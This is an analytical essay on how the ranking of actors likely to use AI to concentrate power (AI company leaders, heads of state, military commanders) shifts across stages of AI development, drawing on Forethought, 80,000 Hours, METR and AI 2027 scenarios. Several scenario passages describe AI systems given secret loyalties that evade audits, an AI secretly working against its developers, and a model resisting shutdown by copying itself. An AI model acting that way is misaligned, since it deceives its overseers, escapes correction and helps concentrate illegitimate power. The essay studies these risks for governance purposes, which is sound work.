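# How the ranking of likely AI power concentrators shifts across stages of AI development

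## Who could use AI to concentrate power, and what a stage is

Power concentration happens when a small group gains control over decisions that many people used to share, and others can no longer reverse it. A general can bring this about by overthrowing a parliament, or an elected leader by stripping the courts of their power to object. Some researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that AI could make this far easier, because someone who commands enough capable AI systems would need much less help from other people.

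The head of an AI company, a president and a general start with different kinds of power, and AI may increase their power at different times. A company leader who looks dangerous while a few firms own the best systems may matter less after a government takes charge of those firms. Any ranking of who is most likely to use AI to concentrate power therefore has to specify the period it applies to.

### Why power has needed other people

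*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers supply military force, civil servants carry out the government's decisions, and a broad workforce produces the wealth that pays for both. All of these people can refuse, and soldiers have often declined to help with coups. In 1973 the US attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, though the next official in line carried it out.

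As that episode suggests, the check sometimes fails. Davidson and colleagues cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters need some active helpers and many more people who stand aside. That is easier to get than mass support, but plotters have almost never managed it in mature democracies.

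Rose Hadshar, one of the report's three authors, made the point more broadly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said that launching a coup, invading a country and running Amazon all take large numbers of willing people, which limits how far a project can stray from what most people will put up with. Her 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million.

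Rulers also need people for their money. Healthy and educated citizens make better workers and pay more tax, so a government has a selfish reason to look after them. The 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Davidson, another Forethought author, includes the argument that the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because countries gained an advantage from an educated and free population, and that AI could reverse this effect. The historical pattern is a tendency at best, because several autocracies industrialised too. But governments do have an incentive to look after their citizens, and it would weaken if most of their revenue came from a few AI companies and very little from wages.

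AI reduces both kinds of dependence by doing work that would otherwise require people. In a rough calculation, Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. If AI came to use computation as efficiently as the brain does, those chips could do the work of between one million and ten billion people, and do it around the clock. The range is wide because researchers don't know how much computation the brain performs, and the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI matches the brain's efficiency. Still, even the low end is several times the workforce of the Manhattan Project.

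Even a very large AI workforce would not remove the check that comes from people's ability to refuse orders if the AI systems could refuse too. The worry is that a developer can train AI systems to obey one person, which no employer can do with people. As Stead and Hobbs explain in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, heads of state have always needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and senior executives. A leader with a loyal AI workforce could do without these people. Davidson and colleagues add that a coup leader could replace even the closest human allies after the coup, so early supporters would have no hold over the regime they helped create.

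One key question is whether AI systems would obey such a leader. Davidson and colleagues do not expect slavish loyalty by default, since there will be pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms as well as instructions. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required, and to refuse to help even when Anthropic makes the request. This could restore part of the old check, but the document comes from a single company, which can rewrite it, and training does not yet make models follow such documents reliably.

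According to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons and AI decision-making in military strategy is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button."

The argument that AI could lead to extreme power concentration depends on AI being able to do most human work and on a few people having much better AI than everyone else. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed forever at its level at the time of the interview, extreme power concentration would not be much of a concern, and big companies' influence would stay roughly within the historical range.

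### Power grabs, and means, motive and opportunity

A power grab is a deliberate attempt to concentrate power, by force, by law or by stealth. The most dramatic kind is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. A leader could also attempt a power grab by law, using AI to find weak points in a constitution and remove the limits on executive power one at a time.

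Power can also become concentrated without a power grab. 80,000 Hours distinguishes power grabs from two slower processes. In one, some people or companies become so rich that they can steer existing institutions or ignore them. In the other, most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests, perhaps because change comes too fast or because powerful people deliberately obscure it. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three matters most. Hadshar expects a mixture, in which wealth buys influence, influence makes it harder for the public to understand what is happening, and both make an eventual power grab easier. If that is right, a list of people likely to attempt a power grab will miss some of those who could end up in control.

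Stead and Hobbs follow Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They count AI-driven power concentration as extreme only if it meets three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a far better model than its rivals meets the first condition but may meet neither of the others. AI differs most from earlier technologies in how it could entrench power. Old regimes often ended when the leader died or the army withdrew its support, but a workforce of AI systems built to preserve the leader's goals could outlast the leader and stay loyal to those goals.

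Companies try to beat competitors and politicians try to win elections, and such ambition alone is not a worrying power grab. Anthropic suggests asking whether an actor gains power through methods widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold it to account, and whether it acts openly. Legality is relevant but doesn't settle the question because, as Anthropic notes, existing laws may not anticipate highly capable AI and could change in ways that make harmful concentration more likely.

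Three terms from criminal investigation are useful for comparing actors. Means are what an actor is able to do, motive is what it wants, and opportunity is whether circumstances let it act without anyone stopping it.

Motive is the least helpful of these for ranking likely power concentrators. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. They list possible motives, including personal glory, ideology and a sincere belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe, and they think the most plausible culprit would start out wanting much less power. They also suspect that many would seize power only if an easy chance came up. On this view, a motive may form after the means and opportunity have appeared, so an observer who waits for signs of bad intent may respond too late.

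Means and opportunity are easier to observe, and an actor can have one without the other. The head of an AI company might have formidable means through exclusive access to AI capabilities, but little opportunity to use them because of rivals, employees and regulators. A president facing a war or a pandemic may have the opportunity, with wide emergency powers and little scrutiny, yet depend on private companies for the AI itself. Much of the argument about who is most dangerous, and when, concerns the point at which one actor has both.

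### The actors

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues identified leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models. In the United States they are private companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The comparison leaves out military budgets and covers different years, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Segal adds that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do. The companies' leaders would also be best placed to give AI systems a secret loyalty, meaning a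 hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve users.

Heads of state already have legal authority over civil servants, police and armed forces, and can pressure companies. They could demand AI systems with a singular loyalty, which openly obey one leader above laws and institutions. Military officials command weapons directly, and armed forces have staged many of history's coups, but these officials do not build frontier AI and would have to get it from someone who does.

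The list also includes two kinds of actor that the April 2025 report does not put at the top. The first is mid-sized states and firms, which lack the leaders' resources but might gain if capable AI becomes cheap and widespread. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers seeking an advantage in chips, energy, data centres or talent, but doubts that they could ever catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. The second is AI systems themselves, which might take lasting control against the wishes of the people they were meant to serve (known as AI takeover).

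The choice of three leading actors is an informed judgment, which the authors support with mechanisms and invented scenarios but no probabilities. *AI-enabled power grabs*, an earlier profile by 80,000 Hours, describes three pathways that match the same actors: developers who seize control, military coups, and political leaders who entrench themselves. The profile adds little independent support because 80,000 Hours based it largely on the Forethought report.

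Davidson and colleagues also do not assign the three actors to stages. They come closest when discussing particular methods. For example, they judge that leaders inside AI projects present the greatest risk of inserting secret loyalties. They ask what various people could do with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, but not in what order those people might get the chance.

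### Four stages, as a hypothesis

A stage is a period of AI development. What AI can do and who controls it mark it out, and calendar dates do not. Two countries can be in different stages in the same year. A plausible sequence for the United States has four:

1. Frontier developers lead. Private companies train the most capable models and decide who may use them.
2. States assert control. Governments gain a decisive say over the developers, through laws, contracts or pressure.
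3. Armed forces and government offices automate. AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials.
4. Industry automates. AI and robots take over physical production, including the production of more robots.

This order is a hypothesis to test, but there is some reason to expect it. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems' secret and singular loyalties become dangerous only once institutions such as governments and militaries deploy AI, whereas a few people could have exclusive access while the best systems are still inside a developer's data centres. So a company leader might be able to concentrate power before a general could. Automated industry would come late because factories and robots take time to build.

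One of their own scenarios shows how the order could fail. A company automates its AI research, replaces its employees, builds a vast base of factories and robots, and uses them to make an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. In this scenario, industry automates before the state has asserted any control. Another scenario fits the order well. A government centralises AI development, the military increasingly replaces soldiers with robots, and the president takes over those robots using cyber capabilities reserved for a few senior officials.

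An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours illustrates another difficulty, which is that a new stage need not bring a new leading actor. A company called Apex AI makes a breakthrough in 2029, and the US government responds by placing all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and by 2035 the economy has tripled. The stages broadly follow the expected order, from company lead to government project to automated economy. Yet the executives end up with the most power, because the council relies on their AI systems, which shape what its members see. Evidence that the stages have arrived in order would therefore not by itself show that the ranking has shifted.

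China may not fit the sequence from the start. Segal writes that there is little question that the Chinese Communist Party commands the country's technology firms, even where their interests diverge from the state's, while in the United States it remains unsettled whether firms or the state should govern AI. The American stages can also overlap, with the state putting pressure on a developer that still leads. In a dispute that began in late 2025 over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran.

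As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. No country yet has an army, a civil service or an industrial base that could run without people, so claims about later stages, when one might, rest on arguments and forecasts.

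## How an actor's rank can change from one stage to the next

Some stages may last much longer than others, and this affects the ranking as much as the actors' strengths do. A company leader might be the most likely person to seize power this month, yet be less likely than a head of state to do it over the next ten years, because the head of state's best chance may come later and last longer. People who seem to disagree about the ranking are therefore sometimes answering different questions, one about who is most dangerous now and the other about who is most dangerous overall.

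### Monthly chances and the length of a stage

An actor's risk in a stage is roughly its chance of success in a typical month multiplied by the number of months the stage lasts. The actor's overall risk is the sum of its risks across the stages.

Suppose companies lead for 24 months, the state leads for the next 36, and AI then runs much of the armed forces and industry for 24 months. The monthly chances in this table are invented and only illustrate how such chances combine.

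| | Company-led stage (24 months) | State-led stage (36 months) | Automated stage (24 months) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 0.05% a month, 1.20% in total | 0.02% a month, 0.72% in total | 0.03% a month, 0.72% in total | 2.64% |
| Head of state | 0.01% a month, 0.24% in total | 0.06% a month, 2.16% in total | 0.08% a month, 1.92% in total | 4.32% |
| Commander of automated forces | 0% | 0.01% a month, 0.36% in total | 0.10% a month, 2.40% in total | 2.76% |

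A different actor leads in each stage: the company leader with 1.2%, the head of state with 2.16% and the commander with 2.4%. The head of state leads in only one stage but ranks first overall, because the risk from a head of state is also high in the automated stage. The head of state's total risk is highest in the state-led stage, even though the monthly chance is higher later, because the state-led stage lasts a year longer.

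If the state-led stage lasts 3 months instead of 36 and every monthly chance stays the same, the commander has the highest overall chance, at 2.43%, against 2.34% for the head of state and 1.98% for the company leader. With these numbers, the commander overtakes the head of state whenever the state-led stage lasts less than about five months. The company leader could come first only if the company-led stage lasted more than five and a half years.

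The ranking that matters for planning also changes over time, because only the remaining risk is relevant. At the start of the state-led stage, the company leader's remaining risk is 1.44%, about a third of the head of state's 4.08%.

Nobody knows the real monthly chances. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up." He reasoned that a few companies will probably control extremely capable AI and their leaders will probably want more influence, but a leader might well balk at doing something egregious, and the attempt might well fail. He then wondered whether 10% was too low, since a coup could come from either a company or the executive branch. His estimate has no time limit and is not broken down by stage.

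Davidson gives reasons to expect the general pattern in the table. Company leaders have exclusive access to their own best systems from the start, but they would have to hide any personal control over the systems they sell to others. A head of state would need to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access, but could openly demand loyal military systems on the grounds that soldiers answer to the commander-in-chief. This suggests that a head of state's chance of concentrating power rises as governments take charge of AI and put it to use. Davidson also thinks that leaders of autocracies have already completed at least half of the steps, so they could be the most dangerous actors at every stage.

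The calculation assumes that danger builds up evenly over time, but it might come mostly from a few decisions, such as whose orders a military AI system must obey. If so, a long stage is no more dangerous than a short one, and a short one could be worse because people would make those decisions in a hurry.

### When stages overlap

The table also shows each stage ending before the next begins, but fast progress could make them overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. People and institutions would not speed up to match. As a thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how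 to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

They also expect larger gains in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A developer could therefore move from automated AI research to far stronger systems while a legislature was still debating how to regulate the earlier ones, and the armed forces could start adopting the new systems before the debate ended.

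*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast written as fiction, describes a sequence this fast. In March 2027, an invented American company called OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers. The government gains a formal share of control in October. By December, in one version of the story, OpenBrain has AI that is much better than the best people at every mental task (superintelligence). In the version where OpenBrain slows down, factories are producing robots by May 2028, many of them for war.

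That leaves about seven months between the state's arrival and the beginnings of an automated army. If the state-led stage in the invented table lasted seven months, the head of state would have a 2.58% chance and the commander 2.47%, nearly a tie. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it plausible that the progress they describe for 2027 could happen up to five times slower or faster, so it might take five years or about ten weeks. Even someone who knew the monthly chances exactly could not be confident of the overall ranking.

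When stages overlap, one actor can also have advantages that the table puts in different stages. If armed forces rushed to adopt AI while one company was still far ahead, its leader would have both exclusive access and a product inside the military. The leader's monthly risk might then be higher than in either stage alone. At an invented 0.15% a month, six such months would add 0.9%, more than the company leader's risk for the whole automated stage.

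The length of a stage is partly a policy choice. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China (Axios, *First look*, 2026). They argue that slowing down would help with several problems, including the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, such a deal delays superintelligence until 2040 (Rodriguez and Cox, Effective Altruism Forum).

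On the simple calculation, doubling the state-led stage to 72 months doubles the risk that the head of state concentrates power during it, from 2.16% to 4.32%, if the monthly chance stays the same. The monthly chance would have to fall by half to offset the extra time. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except their models' trained parameters so that outsiders can check their work, and the 2040 scenario includes spreading the technology's power widely. Measures like these could lower the monthly chance enough, but nobody has shown that they would.

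### Decisive acts that come early

Someone might make a takeover possible years before it becomes visible. *AI 2027* discusses a power grab in which one or a few people at a company give its AI systems a secret loyalty and have those systems build their successors the same way. Governments and armed forces then adopt the successors in good faith. The plotters may have taken the decisive step several model generations before they act.

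Kokotajlo and colleagues add that a leader could begin with open authority and turn it into hidden control. If a company's AI systems have to follow the chief executive's orders, the chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly and wholeheartedly obedient. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal, so training the first systems to follow the law might not prevent it.

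Davidson made a related point on the AXRP podcast. He thinks a head of state with exclusive access to superior AI would probably not attempt a coup right away. The most obvious move would be to use the AI for advice on getting loyal AI systems into critical institutions, by political manoeuvring or by stealth.

If this is right, the calculation should assign each chance of success to the stage when the decisive act took place and to the person who committed it. Suppose that in half of the takeovers the table attributes to the head of state and the commander in the automated stage, the forces involved secretly answered to a company leader who had compromised them in the company-led stage. Reassigning that half raises the company leader's overall risk from 2.64% to 4.80%, and lowers the head of state's to 3.36% and the commander's to 1.56%. The company leader would then pose the greatest risk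 during the company-led stage, when nothing would seem to be happening to anyone else.

How far this argument holds depends on whether hidden control could last, since a longer gap between the early act and the takeover gives investigators more chances to find it. Davidson points out that a new testing method might expose a secret loyalty five years later, if somebody had kept a copy of the model. He also doubts that one general-purpose model would run all the weapons. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised systems, and contractors and security staff would review the designs, so keeping a hidden loyalty intact through all of them might be too hard.

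The early act need not be secret or technical. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the most capable AI from late 2027, and elections continue. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that the committee's members, with superintelligent advice, would have foreseen a power struggle and fought it out in 2028. Observers waiting for soldiers in the streets would have missed that struggle. By 2030 the members would probably know whether their hold on power was stable, even if outsiders could not tell.

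### How one attempt affects the next

Adding up the table also assumes that the actors' chances are independent, which they are not. If a company leader took lasting control in the company-led stage, no head of state could do so later. The correction is minor when the chances are this small. The three overall figures add up to 9.72%, while the exact chance that somebody succeeds during the seven years is about 9.3%. The correction would be much larger if the company leader had, for example, a 40% chance of succeeding in the company-led stage, because the later figures would then apply only in the other 60% of cases.

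A failed attempt to seize power also changes the odds. If investigators exposed a plot inside a company, the government might well take the company over, which would lower the company leader's chance and raise the head of state's. In *AI 2027*, a leak is enough to make the government tighten its control. A whistleblower gives the press a memo about a model that appears to be working against its developers, and officials already fear that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust and back off only after employees protest. Steps against a dangerous company can thus make it easier for a dangerous president to seize power. But exposure could also lead to laws that limit everyone, so it's hard to say in advance whether a failed attempt makes the later stages more or less dangerous.

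A partly successful power grab in one stage may raise the same actor's chances in the next. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so seizing one may leave an actor far from full control. It would still bring wealth and influence that make the next step easier.

### Two scenarios that pass power in different orders

*AI 2027* and the 80,000 Hours scenario about the fictional Apex AI start from nearly the same place, but different actors end up with the most power. In both, an American company automates AI research, the government fears losing to China, and a joint body of officials and executives comes to oversee the technology.

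In the race ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, power passes from the leading AI company, OpenBrain, to a joint committee of the company and the government, and then to the AI. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, and the leading Chinese company is two months behind after stealing one of its models. The president holds off on nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, and the joint committee is set up only in October. The company and the government keep using AI that secretly works against them and deploy it throughout the military, and the AI kills everyone.

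In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down AI development at the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Control rests with a committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress or keeps it for good.

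In 80,000 Hours' scenario, Apex's rivals, including those in China, are only months behind. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats on the government's council and to supply the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, when the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and another company 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. Power formally passes from the company to the council, but in practice it returns to Apex's executives. By 2035 they are strong enough to seize the council openly but don't need to.

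The officials' ability to check the AI for themselves seems to matter more than the size of the lead, which does not explain the difference because both companies are only months ahead. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, the whole committee must approve changes to the models' rules, and dozens of outside researchers examine the systems. Apex's council, by contrast, gets its information through Apex. If the 80,000 Hours scenario is realistic, formal control over a developer is of little use to a president who still depends on the developer's systems to know what is going on.

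No commander of automated forces takes power in either scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a military coup is the easiest power grab to imagine, but they expect AI systems from the company's data centres, or their direct successors, to design and pilot the robot army. Whoever controls those systems would then control the army, whatever the official chain of command. If so, much of the commander's 2.4% in the invented table should go to whoever controls the AI systems.

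The two scenarios are fictional and not independent of each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues informed theirs with about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but parts of it draw on Forethought's work, and the 80,000 Hours scenario comes from Forethought's Rose Hadshar. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence. Their differences are more useful because they show which assumptions the ranking depends on.

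*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tests one of those assumptions by placing two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, which was closer to the real state of competition at the start of 2026. The rivals merge, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut down its untrustworthy model. He then uses the Defense Production Act in the opposite direction, selling most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged rival. OpenBrain, which led the first stage, loses its position to a competitor backed by the state.

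Besides narrowing the lead, the scenario has the untrustworthy model resist shutdown and spread copies of itself, and it makes the government somewhat more competent. The project kept the dates the same but thinks that much the same events could unfold in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how quickly AI improves once it is doing the research than on the year it starts.

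## Private developers while they hold the lead

The leaders of frontier developers come first in the assumed order because they can use the strongest AI before anyone else. At the end of 2026 they still depend on many people, including their own staff, but they would depend on far fewer if AI took over building better AI. Most of the evidence on how close AI is to doing so comes from one company, Anthropic. It let outsiders examine its internal data in the autumn of 2026 and had to publish a good deal about itself to sell shares.

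### What company leaders have and what they lack

A developer usually works with its models for months before selling them. Davidson and colleagues note that employees can use versions with few safety restrictions, and that in April 2025 companies did not have to tell the public what their internal models could do. During this time, hardly anyone outside the company knows how capable the next model is, and the company's leaders decide what that model works on.

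Leaders can also steer computing power towards their own projects. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter. Very few organisations can compete on this scale, but Anthropic can pay only if its revenue grows quickly or investors keep providing money.

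Developers write the rules of behaviour for their models too, so a decision at one company can change how AI treats millions of users.

Whether anyone inside a company can overrule its leaders depends partly on who holds the votes. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, and points out that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. So although the chief executive formally answers to a board whose majority he does not choose, the seven co-founders have an unusual amount of control in practice.

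None of this gives a company leader soldiers, police or the power to make laws. A government can sue a developer, search its offices or hold back its products, as the American government did with some model releases in 2026. Employees can also check the leader's power, because they can see what the company is building, resign in protest or talk to journalists and officials.

People in the AI industry have worried for years about one person gaining too much control. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary, includes an email from court documents in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever objects to a structure that would let one person become a dictator if they chose to.

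### Exclusive access and secret loyalty

Exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks, can result from caution as easily as from ambition. A developer whose model is dangerously good at hacking or designing weapons has good reasons to keep it from the public, and perhaps from most of its own staff. Davidson and colleagues doubt that such limits would bind the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it saves time or lowers the company's legal risk. Employees would find this hard to prevent. Heads of state and military leaders could make similar demands in the name of national security.

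A company leader with the best AI still has no authority over an army or a ministry, but AI systems secretly loyal to the leader could give them influence over both. Company leaders are best placed to arrange this, though Davidson and colleagues think that a senior employee, a government official or a foreign adversary might also try. The loyalty could already be in place when the military begins checking the systems.

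It is unclear whether anyone would find a secret loyalty in an AI. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that the deceptive behavior that researchers had trained into AI systems was basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. They expect both detection and concealment to improve. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data. Exclusive access would then help protect a secret loyalty, and the loyalty would extend exclusive access, since the AI could save its best work for the person it secretly served.

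### Why automated research would strengthen company leaders

If AI did most of the research, a leader would need fewer employees to cooperate. Today a plot to change a major model's loyalties would involve a lot of technical work, and the people doing it could refuse or report it, but AI systems might do neither. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the AI to have ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would hurt productivity. The AI then carries out requests that are unethical but not illegal, including ones that could later make a coup possible. Automation would also leave fewer potential witnesses, because fewer people would need access to the company's strongest models.

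The leading developer might lose track of its own work too. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work. Anyone who replaced skilled staff with AI would have to rely on that AI to report what it was doing.

Automated research could also widen the lead over rivals. Frontier AI already favours a few large companies, because training a model costs an enormous amount and serving one more customer costs little. The first company to build AI that can improve AI might pull far ahead.

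The lead could grow even if rivals stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose a competitor follows the same path as the leader, three months later. If both companies start to improve twice as fast, the competitor is still three months late, but those three months now contain six months of progress at the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, they would contain two and a half years of progress.

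Outsiders would probably know less as well. Fewer employees would be able to tell them anything, and companies would have more reason to protect research methods that had become so valuable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, faced limits on what it could publish when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its own highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is sensible, but it would justify more secrecy as the research got faster.

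### How much AI already speeds up research

METR's study lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

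The factor of two is a central estimate. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to messier work. However, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and found no bottleneck to further progress.

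METR understood that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. This may be the most important finding for a company leader's power, because it means that Anthropic's leaders, at least, still needed their researchers in October 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for when automated research becomes dangerous. The company reaches it if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if it observes or expects a doubling in its rate of AI progress, compared with the rate without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly has a lot to do with the increase.

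Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It was judging by its general pace of progress and by the models it expected to build, and not by its observations of the models it already had. A day earlier it had published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

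The company had come close to the threshold months before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97, as Zinner reports. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic also told investors in November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened, so even the people running a developer may learn late that their own position has changed.

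Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic had already passed the threshold by early November. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. In the policy's example, doubling overall progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which means researchers would have to make three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

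Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them work faster does not speed up their discoveries by the same amount. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten after allowing for easy discoveries running out. Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about 12 times.

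The result depends on a simple model, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. It also describes how much faster the existing staff can work, so it doesn't show that a developer could do without them. A plot that needed fifty willing engineers last year might need five now, but it would still depend on those five agreeing to take part.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that at some point in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate of the speed-up influenced the forecast most, so the date could be a good deal later if the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

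### A chief executive who takes over quietly

The AI Futures Project's scenario, set in the world of *AI 2027*, shows how a company leader could use this period. By July 2027, AI does most of the research at the fictional company OpenBrain. Its chief executive wants a wonderful future for humanity and also likes being in control, and he expects the government to panic and push him aside. He has an AI assistant that never refuses his requests and that nobody monitors.

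In August the chief executive has the assistant make the company's next AI systems secretly loyal to him, and puts off deciding whether to use them. The president sets up an oversight committee later that year, and the chief executive loses his special privileges, but by then the AI that the committee relies on serves him.

Early in 2028 the committee, with the AI's encouragement, persuades the government to combine all American frontier projects under OpenBrain. Suspicious rival executives get permission to audit OpenBrain's AI, but their weaker systems find nothing. The AI then spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces. It helps everybody with speeches and strategy, but it helps OpenBrain's chief executive more. An ally of his wins the presidency, and the chief executive governs from behind the scenes without staging a coup.

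The project states that its story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The story also assumes that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive wants power enough to seize it if given the chance.

The project concedes a tension between the assumptions about AI's goals. If nobody can check whom the AI serves, the chief executive can't either. An AI loyal to him would look almost the same from outside as one that was using him until it could turn on him. He would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and the project suggests this might deter some would-be plotters.

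Members of the project's team put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that the world avoids an AI takeover. Someone who thought the chance of an AI takeover was 50% would halve these figures to get the overall chance. The estimates are guesses, and would be higher if they included small groups as well as individuals.

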